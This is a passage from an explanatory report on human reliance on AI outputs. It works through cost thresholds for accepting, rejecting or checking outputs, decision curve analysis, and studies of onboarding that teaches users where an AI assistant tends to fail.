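A user can often check an output before deciding. Suppose a check costs k, catches a share s of wrong outputs, and wrongly rejects a share f of right ones. Its expected cost is

k + (1 − p)(1 − s) × Co + p × f × Cu

In the contract example, suppose it costs $10 to have a paralegal compare the assistant's reading with the clause, and that this check catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct readings. The expected cost is $10 for the check, $20 for missed errors and $0.95 for needless rejections. The total of $30.95 is less than the expected cost of either accepting or rejecting the reading without a check.

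With these costs, checking costs the least when p is between 0.913 and 0.993. Below that range the lawyer should read the clause herself, and above it she should accept the assistant's reading. Doctors also have two thresholds when they can order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split their single threshold into one where the doctor is indifferent between testing and ruling out the disease, and another where she is indifferent between testing and starting treatment.

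The range shrinks as the check gets more expensive, and it disappears at about $38. The check's quality matters as much as its price. At 95% accuracy, a $10 check that catches fewer than about 63% of errors costs more than having the lawyer read every clause.

A check that never or rarely changes a decision has little or no value. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven language models on 74 scenarios in which they could verify a collaborator's reliability at a cost. Skipping the check was the best choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046. Six of the seven models ran it anyway, which raised their expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. The experiment didn't include people, but the same calculation applies to a compliance department that adds a sign-off no one ever withholds.

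Better AI doesn't always make checking cheaper. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. In the contract example, if the assistant improves to 99% accuracy and the paralegal still catches 80% of errors, checking costs $14.99 and accepting costs $20. If she catches only half of them, checking costs $20.99 and is no longer worthwhile. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, handing the check to another AI doesn't fully solve the problem, because an accountable person still has to verify that AI's work.

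### Comparing the total cost of each error

Which error to reduce first depends on how often users make each one and how much it costs. An audit like the one described in the previous section can measure the frequencies. Suppose that among 1,000 readings by the contract assistant, users accept 80% of the 50 wrong ones and 93% of the 950 right ones. They accept 40 wrong readings, which cost $80,000, and reject an average of 66.5 right ones, which cost $3,325. Eliminating underreliance would save less than a twentieth of what overreliance costs.

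Now suppose the assistant looks for refunds that suppliers owe the company. Claiming a refund that isn't due costs $200 in staff time and apologies, while ignoring a valid one forfeits $400. With the same accuracy and user behaviour, overreliance costs $8,000 and underreliance $26,600.

The team is considering a warning that would reduce acceptance of wrong outputs from 80% to 60% and acceptance of right outputs from 93% to 85%. For every 1,000 outputs, users would accept 10 fewer wrong outputs but reject 76 more right ones. This would save $16,200 on contracts and lose $28,400 on refunds, before counting any extra time the warning takes.

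| Cost per 1,000 outputs | Contracts | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Users as they are | $83,325 | $34,600 |
| Users with the warning | $67,125 | $63,000 |
| Accept everything | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Reject everything | $47,500 | $380,000 |
| Check everything for $10 | $30,950 | $19,600 |

Neither group of users does as well as the best blanket policy for its task. The company would save most by checking every contract reading and accepting every refund suggestion, so it should consider those policies before it tries to improve its users' judgment. This result depends on users being poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they could reject most wrong refund suggestions and hardly any right ones, relying on their judgment would save more than accepting every suggestion.

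### Estimating what an error costs

The cost of an accepted error depends partly on whether anyone catches it later. The $2,050 in the contract example could be the average when a second reviewer catches half of the misread clauses, at $100 of rework each, and the other half end up in signed contracts, at $4,000 each. If the reviewer caught 90%, the average would fall to $490. Subtracting the $50 saved by not having the lawyer read the clause would make Co $440 and the threshold 0.898. Accepting a reading would then be cheaper than rejecting it, though the $10 check would still be cheapest. A team should use the reviewer's measured catch rate, since she may trust the assistant as much as the first user did.

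The severity of errors also varies within a product. A misread liability cap may cost a hundred times as much as a misread notice period, so a threshold based on their average cost will be too low for one and too high for the other. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm when the illness is severe. Reversibility matters for the same reason. A mistake that users can undo within a day causes a day's delay and the work of fixing it, but for one they can't, the estimate has to include everything that follows, including unlikely disasters absent from the team's own records.

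The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the harm. Suppose the employee using the contract assistant bears a tenth of the cost of an accepted error but spends her own time on checks and rereading. Accepting costs her $10, checking $12.95 and rejecting $47.50, so she accepts. The company then loses $100 per reading instead of the $30.95 it would lose if she checked. Training her to trust the assistant less wouldn't address the cause, because she hasn't misjudged it.

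*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a mathematical model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check. In the paper's default settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and both success and failure matter more to the institution than to the worker. Under these settings, a worker of middling speed who is bad at spotting errors does best for herself by delegating without checking, which raises her payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 but lowers the institution's from 6.75 to 4.9. A slightly better checker may switch to verifying, so small differences in skill can produce large differences in behaviour. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to estimate the losses for everyone affected and then to ask whose losses the user feels. Paying users for accuracy is one way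 to bring their interests closer to the institution's, and it improved users' choices in some of the experiments described earlier.

Users also pay for verification. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey study of the work people do to make AI usable, checking is harder in poorer settings because of unreliable internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference sources. A check that costs $10 at headquarters might cost $30 in a field office, and at that price the contract readers would do better to reject the output and read the clause themselves.

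If each error does the same harm, one misreading repeated in fifty contracts does as much harm on average as fifty unrelated misreadings. The repeated error is worse if total harm grows faster than the number of cases, for instance if fifty suppliers sue at once. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of financial firms whose AI systems all misinterpret the same news and set off a crash. They also warn that organisations which buy the same system share its weaknesses, so one may not be able to catch another's mistake. But a repeated error is easier to notice, and a team can fix it once for everyone.

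Loss of skill doesn't fit well into either cost. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people who let AI do their thinking will lose the ability to judge its output. This could happen whether the output is right or wrong, so it is better to treat the loss as a small added cost for every unchecked acceptance. If that cost is d, the threshold becomes (Co + d)/(Co + Cu). Adding $5 raises the contract threshold only from 0.976 to 0.978. Nobody knows what the added cost should be, though, and a training programme for junior lawyers might reasonably set it far higher.

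### Asking experts for the ratio

Experts who can't estimate the cost of either error in money can often say how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. A team could ask its lawyers how many clauses they would reread to find one misreading. If they say "up to 41", they would reread 40 correctly read clauses to find one misread clause, so they consider an accepted error 40 times as bad as a needless rejection.

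Doctors reveal the same ratio when they choose a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%. His choice implies that missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. Such thresholds can differ widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

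These judgments are rough. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have made several attempts to quantify treatment thresholds but haven't agreed on a method. Survey ratings are a weaker substitute. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people who accept, verify or discard AI-generated content, rates the stakes of each subject from 0 to 1, based on surveys about trust in AI. Medicine scores 0.95 and simple explanations of everyday questions score 0.20. The order is sensible, but a team that weighted errors by these scores would understate the harm of medical errors, which would count less than five times as much as bad explanations of everyday questions.

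### Decision curves, failure rankings and absolute limits

Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests, requires only the ratio between the harms of the two errors. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains that the gain from a correct positive decision and the loss from a false one are usually impossible to measure separately. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the method's central quantity, net benefit, to a trader's profit. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the ratio of harms is the exchange rate between them.

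They use an invented group of men with raised levels of a prostate cancer marker, of whom 10% have high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. For a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. If she considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad, the net benefit is 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for biopsying everyone, so she should skip the test and biopsy everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of ratios that a reasonable doctor might choose.

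For AI reliance, a wrong output takes the place of the disease and rejection takes the place of the biopsy:

net benefit = share of outputs that are wrong and rejected − (Cu/Co) × share that are right and rejected

The contract users reject 10 wrong readings and 66.5 right ones in 1,000, and Cu/Co is 1/40, so their net benefit is 0.0083. Rejecting everything has a net benefit of 0.0263. Multiplying either figure by 1,000 outputs and by $2,000 gives the saving compared with accepting everything, so decision curves and expected costs always rank the options the same way. Expected cost has an advantage when a measure costs money, because the team can subtract its price directly. Vickers and colleagues instead subtract a "test harm", which they derive from how many people a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case.

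They also show why a good ranking of risks isn't enough. Dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten leaves the order unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and decline the biopsy. An AI's confidence scores can go wrong in the same way. A team has to confirm that outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are right about 95% of the time before it compares the scores with a threshold.

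Engineers often rank problems by failure mode and effects analysis instead. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. For the contract assistant, a team might score overreliance 8, 4 and 7, which gives 224, and underreliance 3, 5 and 9, which gives 135. By this measure overreliance is less than twice as important as underreliance, but it costs 24 times as much. The scores only rank failures, so their product isn't a meaningful quantity. The method is still a good way to find failures nobody had thought of, whose costs the team can then estimate.

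A third approach gives irreversible harm absolute priority, so that no amount of saved time can justify a death. Minimizing expected cost allows that trade if the time saved is large enough, which many people find unacceptable. Taken literally, though, this rule of absolute priority forbids accepting any output that has the slightest chance of causing a death. It also doesn't settle what to do when rejecting the output could cause a death.

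A limit on how often an error may occur is more practical. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an automated system that chooses between cheap and expensive checks while keeping both false acceptances and false rejections below set rates. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) adds that strict limits on both errors may require the expensive check more often. In the contract example, the $10 check leaves an accepted error in 1% of readings. If the company set a limit of 0.5%, it would have to find a better check or reject everything. Rejecting everything costs $16.55 more per reading than checking, and would be cheaper only if each accepted error cost more than $3,655. This figure shows managers how much their limit implies they would pay to avoid an error, and they may decide that it is worth paying.

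### Is overreliance the worse error by default?

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* that designers should deal with overreliance first. They studied 61 community health workers in rural India, who often work with limited training and little supervision. Each worker saw four mock chatbot answers and said whether she would follow each one. Half of the answers in the study were wrong. On routine questions, the workers said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones.

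The authors reason, in part, that a worker who rejects a right answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. If she follows a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose, so they argue that being cautious is usually safer than being confidently wrong.

This argument is weaker where existing care is poor, because failing to improve that care can do serious harm. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves write that a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, can threaten lives. In one of their test questions, a woman wants to give birth in a medical facility against her family's wishes, and the right answer is to keep counselling the family. A worker who rejects that advice may leave the woman to give birth at home, which is the existing standard of care and the harm the chatbot was meant to prevent.

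Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis could cause preventable deaths. They offer this as an illustration, without figures. In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists who ignored the system's correct marks would presumably have lost some of that gain.

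Much of the dispute disappears once a team prices each kind of output separately. Consider a chatbot that advises health workers whether to send a patient to hospital:

| Chatbot's advice | Worker accepts it when it is wrong | Worker rejects it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Send her to hospital | Unnecessary journey | Missed emergency |
| No need for hospital | Missed emergency | Unnecessary journey |

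The worker can miss an emergency by overrelying on the chatbot when it advises against hospital, or by underrelying on it when it advises a referral. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary journey, she should follow advice to refer whenever it has more than about a 5% chance of being right, and advice not to refer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. A rule that always treats overreliance as worse would cause her to ignore referrals that would save lives.

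How often each error occurs also matters. If a real chatbot was right 95% of the time, rather than half the time as in the Indian study, and workers behaved as they did on the routine questions, then in 1,000 answers they would reject about 145 right ones and follow about 29 wrong ones. Overreliance would do more total harm only if following a wrong answer was at least five times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

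Some changes reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, so there is no need to choose between them. Wadhwa and colleagues presented the same health content in several voices, and the version that spoke for the health department had lower rates of both errors than the neutral one. On routine questions, workers followed 90.5% of its right answers and 9.1% of its wrong ones, compared with 81.8% and 55.6% for the neutral version. The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only about thirty responses on those questions. A change that reduces both errors is worth making regardless of which does more harm, unless the change itself is too expensive.

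Ibrahim and colleagues argue more broadly that overreliance should be a central concern. They cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that an AI had invented, and they used language models to identify overreliance in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. Overreliance accounted for a sustained share of the incidents over the past decade. However, people rarely file a report when a user ignores a correct answer, so the database can show that overreliance does harm but not that it does more harm than underreliance.

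Reducing overreliance first is a sensible default when users do well without the AI and a wrong output would lead them to do something they can't undo. This is true of a lawyer filing a brief, but often not of a health worker who has no doctor to call. Some of the AI errors she accepts may be ones she would have made anyway. Hunter and colleagues count following advice as overreliance only if the person would have done better alone.

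### Testing the decision when costs are uncertain

A team rarely knows either cost precisely, but it may not need to. It can calculate the ratio of costs at which a measure breaks even and ask whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower:

break-even Co/Cu = (p × drop in acceptance of right outputs) / ((1 − p) × drop in acceptance of wrong outputs)

For the warning in the contract example, the break-even ratio is (0.95 × 0.08)/(0.05 × 0.20), or 7.6. The estimated ratio is 40, so the estimate could be five times too high without changing the decision.

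The team should then vary both costs together, because two moderate mistakes in the same direction can matter more than one large one. Suppose an accepted error could cost anywhere from $500 to $5,000 and a needless rejection from $30 to $120. The warning's net saving per 1,000 readings would be:

| | Cu = $30 | Cu = $50 | Cu = $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co = $500 | $2,720 | $1,200 | −$4,120 |
| Co = $2,000 | $17,720 | $16,200 | $10,880 |
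| Co = $5,000 | $47,720 | $46,200 | $40,880 |

The warning loses money in only one of the nine combinations, but counting users' time could change that. If the warning takes 30 seconds to read and a lawyer's time costs $120 an hour, 1,000 readings cost $1,000, which is most of the $1,200 saving in the top row. The team should next find out whether accepted errors could cost as little as $500, since no other cost estimate in the table puts the decision in doubt.

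It should set these ranges before it sees the results, or it may choose ranges that favour the measure it already prefers. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that identifies malignant samples. It plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but interprets only those from 0.05 to 0.30, a range fixed in advance. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to an expert at the lower end of that range, and 2.3 times as bad at the upper end.

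If the result still depends on which estimate is right, the team has to act on its best guess. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing between two buses when hurrying home. If one has averaged 30 minutes and the other 35, the rider should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The comparison applies better to a warning that the team can remove next week than to a redesign that takes a year. Before a redesign, it may be better to collect more data.

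The AI's accuracy needs the same treatment as the costs. If the contract assistant improved from 95% to 99% and the warning still changed acceptance rates by the same amounts, the warning would keep users from accepting 2 errors per 1,000 readings and cause 79 needless rejections. The break-even ratio would rise from 7.6 to 39.6, and the saving would fall from $16,200 to $40, far less than the cost of the time users spend reading the warning.

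## Onboarding: teaching users where the AI fails

Onboarding is everything a team tells users, shows them and has them practise before they use an AI for real work. Unlike a general warning, it can teach users where the AI tends to fail. A lawyer who knows that the contract assistant often misreads clauses that refer to another document can reread those clauses and still accept most of the rest. Good onboarding therefore reduces what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

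The team first finds the kinds of cases on which the AI does better or worse than the users, and describes each kind in words that users can apply. It then shows them examples of both, lets them practise with feedback, and tests them before they start real work. Users may do best to follow the AI even on a kind of case that it often gets wrong, if they would get it wrong more often themselves.

Users can't easily predict where an AI will fail from their own sense of what is hard. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a study of ways to familiarise people with an AI partner, points out that human teammates have a basic similarity in how they think and behave that people and AI lack. An AI may handle a difficult case well and still fail on one its user finds trivial, which would be unusual for a human colleague.

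### What users want to know first

Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists for *"Hello AI"* (2019) before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its point of view, such as how strict it was on borderline cases. A pathologist who knows that an AI leans towards severe grades can treat a severe grade as weaker evidence than a mild one, which she couldn't do if she knew only its average accuracy.

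In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew on that study to make a one-page "human-AI card". It lists the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, what its developers trained it to do, and how accurate the AI and people each are. In one experiment, people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The card for that task listed an accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on images with more than five traffic lights (90%), none (86%), and one to four (62%).

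These last figures are accurate but hard to use, because a user has to know how many traffic lights are in the image, which is more than the task asks her to find out. The card also listed an accuracy of 83% for images without cars, which she can use because she can often see whether there are cars before she decides about the light. A useful description depends only on things the user can observe before she knows the answer.

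The comparison between people and AI can also be inaccurate. Participants who later did the task alone got 78.5% right, which almost eliminated the six-point advantage the card gave the AI. A team should measure the accuracy of the people who will use the product, and measure it again if the staff or the work changes.

### Finding where users' habits are wrong

Mozannar and colleagues developed an algorithm, IntegrAI, to find cases where users would do better if they relied on the AI differently. A list of weak spots drawn only from the AI's errors may include some that don't matter for onboarding. If users already ignore the AI on a certain kind of case, a lesson about it wastes their time.

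For each case, the onboarding method needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer people give alone, and a record of whether people used the AI's answer when they had the choice. The AI must not have seen the cases in training, since that would make it look more accurate than it is. For the traffic-light task, the human data came from 25 people who did the task both without and with the AI, before any onboarding.

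The algorithm then converts each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. A region is a cluster of neighbouring cases that share one rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". The value of a rule in a region is

gain = errors under users' present habits − errors if they follow the rule

Suppose the data include 100 images of empty motorways at night. Users currently get 30 of them wrong, but would get 12 wrong if they always used the AI's answer. The rule "use the AI" therefore has a gain of 18 and is worth teaching. If users already made only 13 errors because they nearly always followed the AI on these images, the gain would be 1, and the algorithm would search for a rule with a larger gain.

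The search adjusts a candidate region's centre and size, and the weight given to each number in the embedding, to maximise the gain. It penalises regions that are too small to be worth teaching, too large to be specific, or too mixed in the decisions their cases require. In one set of tests, the size limits were 1% and 20% of all cases, and the target was for the same decision to be right in at least 80% of a region's cases. After adding a region, the algorithm recalculates the gains and searches for the next one. Outside the regions it finds, it treats users as keeping their present habits.

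Following the rules for ten regions found this way gave an error rate of 17.8% on new traffic-light images, compared with about 19% for regions from three other methods. The method had no advantage on a task of judging a text's sentiment. It also did badly on a harder test, in which the researchers simulated an AI and users with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. It scored 0.02 for the road images and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would produce. Rules can evidently reduce errors without matching the real strengths and weaknesses, so someone who knows the work should read the cases in each region before the team teaches a rule about them.

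### Turning regions into lessons

Users can't interpret a region in an embedding, which is a set of coordinates, so IntegrAI has a language model describe it in words, starting from 15 examples inside the region and five outside. The algorithm then searches for two counterexamples, the case outside the region that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and prompts the model for a new description.

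Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a region of night-time motorway images without cars. The first description mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because image captions rarely mention what isn't there. The search then found an image outside the region, of a busy city street at night, that closely matched this description. After two rounds, the description was of a clear, uncongested motorway at night in various weather conditions. Examples from outside the region also help keep the description from being too broad. When the researchers left them out, the model described a set of images containing apples as "fruit".

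A team without this software can run the same test by writing a description, asking a colleague to sort new cases with it, and revising it wherever the colleague makes mistakes.

People often remember what they have worked out themselves, but users left to discover the patterns may get them wrong. In an earlier study by the same group, participants looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions of the regions. Only half did so accurately, which left the rest without an accurate rule to follow. The accurate half went on to perform significantly better, though they may have been more able or more careful.

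In the newer procedure, users first do a few cases alone and read the card. Each lesson then starts with a case from one region. Users answer it with the AI's output available and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description of the region, the rule, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of other cases from the region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

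### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic-light task and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones, answered the MMLU questions and gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light study. In some versions, a dashboard also showed the relevant rule as a recommendation during the task.

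| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2%). People also spent 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8, and chose the AI's answer on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. Since accuracy rose while people used the AI more, the lessons can't have worked only by making them suspicious of it.

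It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with feedback on cases from a rival algorithm's regions but never saw descriptions or rules, and got 80.4% right. That group's improvement over the card alone was not statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit, and it is also the easiest part to copy.

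The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people had little to gain from knowing when to ignore it. Mozannar and colleagues add that its explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people could already see when to think for themselves. Everyone in the study had read the card, so the experiment doesn't show that people with no introduction would have done as well.

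Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy on the exam questions by about five points and added six seconds per question. The researchers call this a weakly significant harm, but the p-value was 0.101 after correction for multiple tests, above the usual 0.05 threshold. On the traffic-light task, people who saw only the recommendations did somewhat better than people who got neither recommendations nor lessons, so the case against showing recommendations without lessons is weak. But adding recommendations to the lessons didn't help on either task, so a team that has taught the rules has little reason to display the recommendations too.

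Before building lessons, a team can use the gap between the baseline and the benchmark described earlier to estimate the most the lessons could achieve. If there is no gap, a single sentence can teach users the best rule.

### Telling users about the AI's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of onboarding for an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The participants were 418 people in the UK, not chosen for medical expertise. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a lot.

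Participants then looked at 15 cases. Each showed a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance.

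Only the fifth version, which disclosed the limitations, reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Even for individual cases, the result depended on which of six performance measures the researchers compared the ratings with. Calibration differed from that of the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy, and the researchers call these differences inconsistent.

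Surprisingly, participants who learned about the limitations trusted the predictions slightly more, giving them an average rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group without examples. Perhaps the disclosure reassured them, but the added trust improves calibration only if they had trusted the AI too little before. Participants only rated their trust and didn't have to accept or reject any predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure would have led to fewer mistakes.

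Experience with the 15 cases didn't make participants better calibrated either, although the researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of calibration over time and had to rely on the level of trust instead. The result is less discouraging given that participants never learned which predictions were right, and someone who can't recognise a melanoma learns very little about an AI's accuracy from watching it make predictions. The lessons on traffic lights, by contrast, gave users the right answer after every practice case.

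Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the onboarding. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, and the onboarding version about 3%. Part of this gap comes from the measure. The AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so identical ratings could be at different distances from its true performance. In the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the onboarding version 5.4%.

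### Practising on failures

Experiencing a system's failures may affect users differently from being told that it can fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied the effect of experiencing failures with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, but they still didn't check all of it. The study was small, and the aid was far simpler than a chatbot.

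In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes similar practice for current AI but does not test it. Users would work through selected failures, along with pairs of cases in which a small change to the input flips the AI's prediction. They would also get a card summarising when to trust the AI, when to double-check it and when not to use it. The pairs seem particularly useful for text because they show the user which detail to look for.

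Practice with failures can make users trust the AI too little. If half of the practice outputs are wrong, users may conclude that the AI is wrong half the time. The team can reduce this risk by including cases where the AI is right and the user's first answer is wrong, and by stating the normal error rate before and after the practice.

The order in which users see the AI succeed and fail might also matter. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that early cues can anchor how people understand and use a system. In one of the studies they cite, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions about cooking videos with an AI's help. Those who saw its strengths first made more errors by following it, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

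Other results suggest otherwise. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes a study in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions had no effect on whether physicians accepted later ones. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who saw only confident predictions during onboarding gave similar ratings to people who saw only unconfident ones. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can't show whether order matters, because all the readers saw correct suggestions first. Since mixing successes and failures from the start has no downside, a team may as well do that rather than open with a product demonstration made up entirely of impressive answers.

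Users also seem to need guidance during practice. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, compared guided and self-paced practice in an unfamiliar logistics game played with an AI partner. Early guidance on using the AI led to much more robust teamwork, and guided teams also tended to score higher. The timing of AI use mattered too, most of all when the stakes were highest.

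The improvement in scores may not carry over to other tasks. In two pilot studies on an open-ended design problem, reported in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024), guided practice again led to more robust teamwork but did not improve performance. Working with an AI more is only worthwhile if it helps, so a team comparing two forms of training should look at decision quality as well as how much people use the product.

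### Why general AI training isn't enough

Building lessons for every product takes time, and many organisations would rather teach their staff once about AI in general. A randomised trial in Pakistan shows how much risk can remain after such a course. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results.

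All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

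Three reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The confidence interval for the difference in average reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

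The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped. No group worked without the AI either, so, as in the mammography experiment, the difference also includes the loss of good advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of general training, including practice in critical evaluation, wasn't enough to protect physicians from the errors of a model that was wrong on half of the cases. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw accuracy cues during use, so training had left room for improvement.

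General training may still help people benefit from the AI's correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of AI suggestions during mock consultations, cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models after training in AI literacy. People who know how to prompt a model get better answers from it. But a general course can't cover the errors of a particular model, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. Combining general and model-specific training makes more sense. The exercise for medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, starts with a lecture on what AI can and can't do and continues with practice on a diagnostic chatbot.

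Standing notices such as "AI can make mistakes" are the shortest form of general training, and there is less reason to expect them to help much. The same notice appears beside every output, so it can't help users tell wrong outputs from right ones. At best, it makes users accept fewer outputs, both right and wrong. They will probably also stop noticing it after a few days.

The evidence on such notices is indirect and not encouraging. In the chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier, a warning didn't stop clinicians from following wrong advice. More specific information may work better. In the hotel-review experiment, stating the AI's accuracy was associated with a smaller discrimination loss than showing a heatmap. A company may need a general notice for legal reasons, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard when estimating how many errors users will catch. A specific notice, such as "Often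 wrong about questions that involve two policies", takes up little more space and helps users see where to look for errors.

### A sample session for a text assistant

Suppose an insurance company gives its customer-service staff an AI assistant that drafts answers to customers' questions using the text of the company's policies. An audit finds that it does well on questions about a single policy but badly on questions that involve two, such as whether travel or home insurance covers a phone stolen abroad.

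| Right answers | Share of questions | Assistant | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 80% | 97% | 90% |
| Two policies | 20% | 70% | 88% |

If staff sent every draft unchanged, 91.6% of answers would be right. If they ignored the assistant, 89.6% would be. If they used the drafts for questions about one policy and wrote their own answers to the others, 95.2% would be. The rule could therefore prevent up to 36 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with sending every draft, and the company can weigh this against an hour of each person's time. If the software could reliably recognise questions about two policies, withholding the draft for those would be better than depending on people's memory. But the customer often doesn't mention the second policy, and only a member of staff who looks at the account will notice it.

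| Time | What staff do |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Answer six questions alone, then compare their score with the assistant's |
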